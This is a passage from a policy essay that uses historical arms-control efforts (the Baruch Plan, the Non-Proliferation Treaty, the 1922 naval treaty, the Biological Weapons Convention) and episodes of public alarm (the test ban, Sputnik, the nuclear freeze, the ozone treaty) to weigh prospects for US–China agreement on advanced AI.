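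If AI reduces the value of aircraft carriers or stealth bombers, the United States has the most to lose because it owns the most. Holding back on AI would not protect that advantage if China could develop the same capabilities. America's nearest equivalent to the British shipyards is its large share of the world's compute. One difference is that foreign attachés could count warships in a harbour, whereas a government may not know that a rival's new model exists.

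### How often a change of rank leads to war

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, counted 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 of them ended in war. His book *Destined for War* (2017) popularised this pattern as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable.

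Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases is less informative than it looks. Even if the cases were a random sample, the count would be consistent with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 50% to 90%. But Allison had to decide which rivalries were serious enough to include, and a rivalry that led to a great war is hard to overlook. China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy in 2010 without a war, and that case is not on the list.

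Some of the wars also fit the description badly. Japan's economy was less than a quarter the size of America's in 1941, so Japan was not about to displace the United States. The First World War is on the list as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, but the political scientist Joseph Nye points out that Germany also feared the growth of Russia. On that reading, a state that expected to decline helped start the war. Kang and Xinru Ma argue in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that theories of this kind come from European history and describe East Asia's past poorly.

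Allison's total includes wars started by either side for any reason, not only preventive attacks. Japan, which he classes as the rising power, attacked in 1941 after an American oil embargo, while the United States was building a fleet that Japan could not match. Japanese leaders expected to be weaker later, so the case resembles a preventive attack by the supposed rising power. It is also a worrying precedent for a policy of denying a rival something essential, although a shortage of chips threatens China's growth much more than its ability to defend itself.

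Both of Allison's cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany within Europe, ended without a war between the rivals. Nuclear weapons are an obvious reason the Cold War rivals were cautious, and they make the older cases a poor basis for estimating the chance of war between the United States and China. At most, Allison's list shows that changes of rank have often been dangerous. It does not measure how fast each change came, which matters as much as the size of the change in Powell's model of bargaining.

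### Would superintelligence reward the first mover?

All the technologies Ding studied depended on people to spread them. People had to train mechanics for steam engines and redesign offices around the computers of 1985. A superintelligent system might do this work itself. It could rewrite a company's software, plan a new way of working and teach the staff, and its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask, in Drezner and colleagues, whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by driving its own diffusion. If it did, the shortage of engineers at the centre of Ding's theory would largely disappear, and the country with the best model and the most compute would also have the advantage in diffusion.

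The leader might also move further ahead if Good's intelligence explosion began in its laboratories. A company could keep its best system for its own research, where rivals could not learn from it. The leader also would not have to wait for economic growth. A few hundred people with a system far better at hacking than anyone else's could threaten a rival's power grid while most of their own country's businesses still used ordinary software. Ding's theory does not cover this kind of power. He told ECIPE that he set out to explain economic productivity, a narrower question than why some states dominate others.

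The argument for diffusion starts from obstacles that intelligence alone does not remove. Hospitals need regulators to approve new methods, factories have to replace equipment that still works, and staff who would lose status resist. Although people expected computers to spread quickly, the economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Ding cites 2015 research that found that new methods now cross borders faster, while the gap between the best firms and other firms in their own country has grown. A Chinese laboratory may therefore copy an American one long before an ordinary American company does.

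Current leads also look too short to create a monopoly. China's models are only months behind America's, and most American businesses do not yet use AI. An economy takes years to reorganise, so a first mover would need a much longer lead to gain much from it across the whole economy.

Ding dates the present wave of AI from 2012, when the program AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. He doesn't expect AI to have a very large effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it fastest. He also expects the United States to do well, because he counts 159 universities there that can train ordinary AI engineers to a basic standard, compared with 29 in China. Kang is less sure, and points to Ding's own figure that productivity gains produced 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. An economy that improved so much by learning to use other people's technology could do the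 same with AI.

Diffusion is probably the better guide to economic rank over the next decade. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, but the causes of the delays in them still exist. History is a much poorer guide to cyber operations and weapons research, where a small organisation can use a new system within weeks without retraining a workforce. A government could therefore face new security threats even if economic change is slow.

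Several facts would help to show which explanation fits AI.

| What to observe | If the first mover wins | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between the leading country's models and its rival's | Grows as AI does more of the research | Stays at some months or shrinks |
| National productivity | Jumps within a few years of a breakthrough | Changes little before 2030, then rises for decades |
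| Engineers | Firms with few of them adopt AI as deeply as firms with many | Firms and countries with many stay ahead |
| Armed forces | The best model gives even an unreformed force a large advantage | Forces that reorganise do better, even with a slightly older model |

The lag is the easiest of these measures to follow but also the easiest to misread. It could grow because export controls are working, and it leaves out unreleased models. Productivity figures are more reliable, but governments revise them for years, so a clear answer may come only after the important decisions have been made. Military advantage may not be visible until there is a war.

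Statistical offices already ask businesses whether they use AI. They could now also ask how many engineers each firm employs and whether it has reorganised its work around AI. If small firms without engineers began to reorganise as thoroughly as large firms with hundreds, Ding's main bottleneck, the supply of engineers, would be easing, and a short lead in AI models would matter much more than a short technological lead did in 1913 or 1990.

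## Historical cases of attempts to control weapons technology

If a short lead in AI brought great power, the United States and China would have strong reasons both to limit the technology by agreement and to suspect each other of cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position in 1946, when the Americans had the atomic bomb and the Soviets were trying to build one. Their talks failed, but governments had more success with the narrower Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Governments also agreed to limit battleships in 1922 and to ban biological weapons in 1972.

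### International ownership of atomic energy

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission of 12 states to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. A committee on the American position, chaired by Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out that March.

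*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) argued that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. The report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would run the world's uranium and thorium mines and own the refineries and every plant that could produce bomb material. Any national uranium mine would then be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it was for.

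Governments and companies could still run small research reactors under licence and, later, power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such fuel was not technically possible. If an AI treaty relies on a safeguard that does not exist yet, that safeguard may also prove impossible.

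The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If the agreement collapsed, every great power would still have plants on its own soil. A government that seized a plant would reveal its intentions before it had a bomb.

### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan in several ways. On 14 June 1946, he gave the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a very different proposal.

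| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines | The Authority runs them | The Authority supervises; private firms can mine | Governments keep them |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce | Governments keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up during a negotiated transition | The United States gives them up once controls work | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
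| Punishment | No position on the veto | No veto for violators | National laws, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no great power could block with its Security Council veto. Gromyko answered that removing the veto violated the UN Charter. By December the two men were closer than their speeches suggested. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the inspectors' work and objected only to losing the veto over sanctions.

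Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the argument about the veto was pointless because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

The order of steps was a more serious problem, because each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, and the United States would surrender its bombs only at the end. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union would have to reveal the only two things it could bargain with, its uranium and its progress in research, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Washington could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information.

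*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which was earlier and milder than Baruch's plan, also made raw materials the Authority's first job. Its chapter on the transition, available from Atomic Archive, told Americans that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down halfway. Stalin would therefore have had much the same objection to it. The Soviet Union later offered to introduce the ban and the controls simultaneously, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, but the two sides still disagreed about how much power the control agency should have.

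On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss called it a triumph for the American plan. But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect. The General Assembly backed the plan by 40 votes to six in November 1948, according to a chronology in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. Neither majority made a difference without Soviet consent, which the plan needed most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb nine months after the Assembly vote.

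### Could Stalin have accepted?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. Their most encouraging finding is that international control of nuclear weapons, a radical idea, became the official policy of the only nuclear power within a year of Hiroshima. But support was shallow. Baruch and his advisers wanted international control only if the United States made no substantial compromise, and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too primitive to catch up soon. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, so better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One reason, which applies to many arms agreements, was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were.

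In an essay republished as Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), James Chace argues that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson proposed it to Truman in September 1945, nine months before Baruch's speech. So even if Stalin would have refused the Baruch Plan, an earlier, more direct offer may have had a chance.

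The Soviet evidence gives this view little support. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In the summer of 1946, Gromyko told a UN committee that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*. Stalin's cables from late 1946, which the historian David Holloway examines in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, look more promising at first, because in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

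However, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had just warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The new bodies would also have come under the Security Council, where Stalin had a veto. He was probably trying to win the public argument and had no intention of opening Soviet plants to foreigners. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Chace may still be right about the autumn of 1945, because Truman did not make the direct approach Stimson had proposed. That December the American secretary of state did take a staged plan for international control to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study the subject. By the time Baruch spoke, an agreement was very unlikely.

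Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States and the Soviet Union would have found a symmetrical bargain more easily if they had been equally strong. This is a reason for some optimism about AI, because American and Chinese models are only months apart, whereas in 1946 the United States alone had the bomb. Inspection is a reason for pessimism, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's experts into its most secret data centres.

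### A preventive attack that did not happen

The American nuclear monopoly is also a useful test of the bargaining models, because the United States knew it would lose its advantage. Several American generals wanted to use force before it did. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, urged the United States to threaten war.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the public was tired of war, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. The air force also had few bombs, only 13 at the end of 1947, and did not know where to drop them. These reasons fit the models, in which high losses make a preventive attack less attractive.

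American leaders also badly overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, seven years longer than it did. Their ignorance may have helped keep the peace, since with better intelligence they would have known how soon the monopoly would end and where to strike.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

After 1946, governments sought more limited controls. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote that technology and check that nobody used it for weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of course slides, faults Atoms for Peace for paying too little attention to diversions of just enough material for a few bombs. India showed the danger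 in 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between unequal states. The five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

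IAEA inspections work much like a financial audit. Each government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. The agency aims to notice quickly if about one bomb's worth is missing, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is hard at the largest plants. At one that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, ten times the threshold.

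President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy was describing a possibility, not carefully forecasting what would happen without a treaty. The United States also reduced West Germany's and Japan's need for a bomb by protecting them militarily, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

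The treaty's failures were of several kinds:

- **States outside it.** India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.
- **Hidden plants.** Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. They learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers, but only in countries that agree to them.
- **Weak enforcement.** Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not add up. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
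- **Attacks despite inspections.** Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although Iran was still a member of the treaty.
- **Little disarmament.** The five recognised nuclear powers all still have their weapons.

North Korea is perhaps the most instructive arms control failure for AI policy, because inspectors did detect the violation. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if inspectors found a violation but no government were willing to act on it.

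*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep dangerous AI from third parties before they limit themselves. But China would have to stop using open-weight models to win friends abroad, a means of influence the Soviet Union never had.

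Hatz also covers "Chips for Peace", a proposal for states to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and together withhold chips from countries that refuse to take part. The plan would offer middle powers such as India more than a request for restraint, but they could object, as many non-nuclear states have, to a permanent division between countries with the technology and those without.

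### The hotline

Slow communication made the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 more dangerous, because some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. This hotline was meant to prevent misunderstandings, which is much easier than getting a rival to give up an advantage, and it placed no limits on weapons.

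In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) argues that the hotline is the wrong template for most AI risk. A few states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under a chain of command, while AI spreads widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang is right that a call between two capitals cannot stop someone who has downloaded a dangerous model. But it could still keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is the narrow purpose of the incident channel agreed in September 2026.

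### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they would rather not have paid for. In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by naming ships that each navy should scrap, starting with American ones. Five states signed a treaty less than three months later.

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and stopped most battleship construction for ten years. There were no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch, so a government could not easily hide an extra one. Weight was harder to check from outside, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers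 exceeded their 10,000-ton limit.

That limit applied to each cruiser, but the treaty did not restrict their number. Navies therefore began competing to build large cruisers, and a further treaty had to restrain them in 1930. A limit on AI chips could similarly push companies to compete harder on more efficient software.

Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later. Japanese nationalists had always resented their country's smaller share of warship tonnage, and the government now wanted parity. The treaty had saved a great deal of money for about 14 years. It ended because one member wanted a different balance of power, not because of visible violations.

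### Biological weapons, 1972

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban them the year before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling, but included no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

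The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked in an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Even a deadly accident did not prove the violation, because the government controlled the evidence. An AI accident inside a secret laboratory could be at least as hard for outsiders to investigate.

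### The four cases compared

| | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Washington Naval Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hiroshima | Spread of the bomb, including China's 1964 test | Cost of a new naval race | American renunciation and a British proposal |
| Years to agreement | None reached before the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 | 7, from a UN resolution in 1961 | Under 1 | 4, from the British proposal |
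| Key states | 2 | 2 superpowers, and perhaps 20 states able to build a bomb | 5 | 2 superpowers and Britain |
| Visibility of the banned activity | Large plants, but in a closed country | High at declared sites, low at secret ones | High for numbers, lower for weight | Very low |
| Verification | Ownership and inspection | IAEA inspections | Attachés and intelligence | None |
| Outcome | Failed | Nine nuclear states; some serious violations | Held for about 14 years, then collapsed | Massive Soviet violation |

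These four cases differ in too many ways to prove which feature mattered most. But the only treaty among them that still has working inspections took the longest to agree, which suggests that a treaty agreed quickly is not necessarily a good one.

### How far AI resembles them

A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. Its purpose is easier to hide, as with biological research, because the same chips, and possibly the same materials and people, can be used to run a harmless medical project or train a dangerous model.

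Uranium is a partial precedent for controlling AI. The UN commission's experts found that uranium and thorium had "a unique role" in atomic energy (*First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council*, 1946), so whoever controlled them could control the bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI because few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model can spread without any more chips changing hands. Researchers are working on verification methods that might partly make up for these problems.

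Critics think the nuclear analogy does more harm than good. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear energy, a well-defined set of techniques that uses specific materials. AI has far more civilian uses, and private companies develop most of it. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas governments in 1946 already knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

Zaidi and Dafoe add another difference between AI and nuclear weapons, which may matter even more to great powers. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, it gains little from extra warheads, so it can accept a limit. With AI, there is no obvious point at which a state has enough. A government that believes the next model could be decisive will find it much harder to stop developing AI than a state with a secure nuclear arsenal would find it to stop building warheads.

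Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ. In her review of 43 works, she finds that researchers use nuclear history to describe rivalry precisely, to learn what to avoid and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. For example, Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that rivals would stay close behind an AI leader even under wartime secrecy. The leader would then have little time for safety work at the end of development.

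Hatz's review included only works that draw on the nuclear case to give advice about AI, so it was bound to find people who considered the comparison useful. Saying that the differences are instructive is also not enough, because a researcher could learn what is unusual about AI by studying AI. Still, her argument works well for problems caused by rivalry rather than physics. The 1946 dispute over who would go first did not depend on anything special about uranium. If an AI agreement began with an inventory of each country's chips, China would have to reveal how many it had obtained despite the export controls, while the United States could keep its lead and decide later whether to continue. Chinese negotiators would have the same reason to object that Gromyko had.

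## Historical cases of public alarm that changed foreign policy

The Baruch Plan was mainly the work of officials and scientists. Public fear mattered more in the next serious attempt to limit nuclear weapons. In March 1954 ash from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to protest against nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet satellite Sputnik also frightened Americans in October 1957, but their government responded by building missiles faster. Fear of superintelligence could likewise lead governments to agree on limits or to compete harder.

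### What the theories predict

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in which he expected public alarm to fade. At first, only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe they can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage they learn what they would have to give up for a solution, and in the fourth their interest declines. Finally, the issue gets less attention than at its peak, but usually more than before the alarm. Downs thought an issue was most likely to follow this cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it had stopped being exciting.

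*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 changes to US government organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, so alarm often creates agencies that keep working after it fades. Housing is an exception, with about the same activity after its 1940s peak as before. Public support can also outlast attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* describes how Americans kept supporting environmental protection after pollution had largely disappeared from their lists of the biggest problems.

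John Kingdon, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that a government is likely to act when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. If nobody has such a proposal ready when the public becomes alarmed, the opportunity will probably pass.

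Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that makes officials notice a problem, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more precisely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, explains that such an event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but many focusing events change nothing. School shootings, for example, attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy. One event is rarely enough, and governments are more likely to act after several.

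All three theories deal mostly with domestic policy, where one government can act alone. Peter Haas, another political scientist, tried to explain cooperation between states. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Haas (1992) argued that governments facing a technical problem they don't understand turn to networks of experts. The members of such a network, or "epistemic community", share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. If they advise several governments at once, those governments may come to want the same thing. Haas accepted that the balance of power limits this effect. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American network of this kind with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control.

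Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads from state to state. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have agreed to reach a tipping point, others imitate them, and eventually people stop debating the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, and about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and it is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time, which limits the theory's use for forecasting.

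### Fallout and the test ban, 1954 to 1963

The American nuclear test Castle Bravo had a yield of 15 megatons, but its planners had expected about six (National Security Archive, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, 2014). The crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese boat about 85 miles away, fell ill, and one died. By the time Japanese authorities warned people about contaminated tuna, shops had sold hundreds of pounds of it, according to the magazine Distillations. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

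Continued nuclear testing kept the public aware of the danger. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in American wheat and milk, so even parents with no opinion on nuclear strategy could worry about what their children were drinking.

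Declassified records show that public alarm over nuclear testing affected the American government. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council in May 1954. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, dismissed the idea of stopping tests as "nonsense" in 1956, as PeaceVoice reports. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, came to think that the political losses from testing outweighed its slight military gains, according to an article on the opinion site OpEdNews. These men were speaking privately, so their remarks are better evidence than their public statements. In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated.

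Public opinion was only one reason they stopped testing. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, which put pressure on Washington. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. This fits Kingdon's theory well, because a workable plan appeared while the public was alarmed.

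By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium on nuclear testing to continue, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984). *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) compared more than 500 surveys on nuclear and foreign policy with what American governments did. It found that support below 50% rarely influences decisions. A popular president can defy a majority of 50–59%, but this gives opponents a good opportunity to fight back. At 60–69%, the public usually gets its way against powerful officials, and at 70–79% few opponents dare to object. But Graham's scale applies only to American decisions. In September 1961 Khrushchev, under pressure from his military, resumed testing, and the United States followed within weeks.

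The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the usual rival explanation for the 1963 treaty, brought both governments close to nuclear war and gave their leaders a new reason to negotiate. But it cannot explain the moratorium four years before it, and the talks soon stalled again over how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory. Khrushchev offered two or three, while the Americans wanted eight to ten and might have accepted five. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

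Kennedy also wanted a treaty because he hoped it would isolate China, which was about to get the bomb. His officials even considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, Khrushchev was ready to give up atmospheric tests once his scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. The treaty left out underground tests because of the inspection dispute, but fear of fallout best explains why leaders still thought a ban on other tests was worth signing.

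The protest movement also supplied a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had co-founded SANE, the largest American group against nuclear testing. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Cousins carried messages from Kennedy to Khrushchev, meeting him for more than three hours in December 1962 and for six the following April. Cousins then proposed the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963, and wrote a draft of it. Wittner sympathises with the movement, but he cites Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who thought the State Department would never have suggested such a speech. The episode is evidence that one very well-connected campaigner influenced policy, more than that mass protest did.

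The Senate approved the 1963 test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the military chiefs had obtained promises of continued underground testing. The superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests, and the public lost interest. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The treaty was a success for public health, but it removed only the part of the danger that people could detect, such as radioactive fallout in their milk, and left the arms race almost untouched.

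### Sputnik, 1957

Sputnik hurt nobody, but it frightened Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to Chicago. Within a year, Congress and Eisenhower had created NASA, a Pentagon office for advanced research, and a large programme to train scientists, engineers and linguists.

Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, partly because American spy planes had photographed its territory, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a promise to build more weapons and close the supposed "missile gap", according to *The Power of Protest*. His government kept expanding the missile force after it learned that the United States was ahead.

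The missile race would have happened without the alarm over Sputnik. The United States and the Soviet Union were already developing intercontinental missiles, and Eisenhower had given the American programme top priority in 1955. The alarm made the race faster and more expensive, and made it harder for politicians to argue for waiting. It is less clear how much of this pressure came from ordinary voters. Graham found that leaders usually mistake the views of a politically active minority for those of the public, and after Sputnik that minority included newspapers, ambitious senators and aircraft companies that wanted to sell missiles.

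Sputnik sped up the race, but it also gave people who favoured limits better access to the president. Burr and Montford note that Eisenhower gave his scientific advisers more influence because of it, and in 1958 those advisers argued that inspectors could verify a test ban.

### The nuclear freeze and the missile treaty, 1980 to 1987

The freeze movement began in 1980 by calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, marched in New York. That autumn, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in nine of them approved it. In Western Europe even larger crowds protested against American plans to station new medium-range missiles there.

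None of this stopped NATO from beginning to deploy the missiles in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks. A year later President Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against an opponent who supported one.

*The Power of Protest* credits a worldwide protest campaign with turning successive American presidents, including Reagan, from building up weapons to limiting them. There is some evidence for this in Reagan's case. In October 1981, more than 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn. The next month, Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In October 1983, he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed. His speeches on the Soviet Union became milder in early 1984, before the election. But Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons,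 so he might have reached the same position without the protests.

Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in March 1985 explains the timing of the treaty much better than the protests do. The protests had peaked by 1983, and the talks had failed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated all 2,692 of their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Reagan's supporters add that Moscow would have had little reason to bargain if NATO had not deployed its own missiles first.

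The protests probably influenced the content of the treaty more than its date. Several of Reagan's officials had supported the 1981 offer because it would calm Europeans and because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. When Gorbachev later agreed to very similar terms, the United States could hardly reject its own proposal.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them (timeline, Bass Connections, Duke University). Attention then declined, much as Downs would have expected, until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their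 use of CFCs by about the end of the century, and later amendments required a full phase-out. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of these chemicals.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) gives much of the credit for the CFC ban to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both decide what to do. *There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe) emphasises the interests of DuPont, the largest producer. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules would create a market for new chemicals that DuPont was well placed to sell.

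The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Industry had spent a decade disputing the science, as Falkner (2005) explains in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. DuPont spent $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s but did not decide to revive that research until 1986, the year it endorsed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves include the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation among the causes. Without the scientists and the public, DuPont would have had little reason to change its mind.

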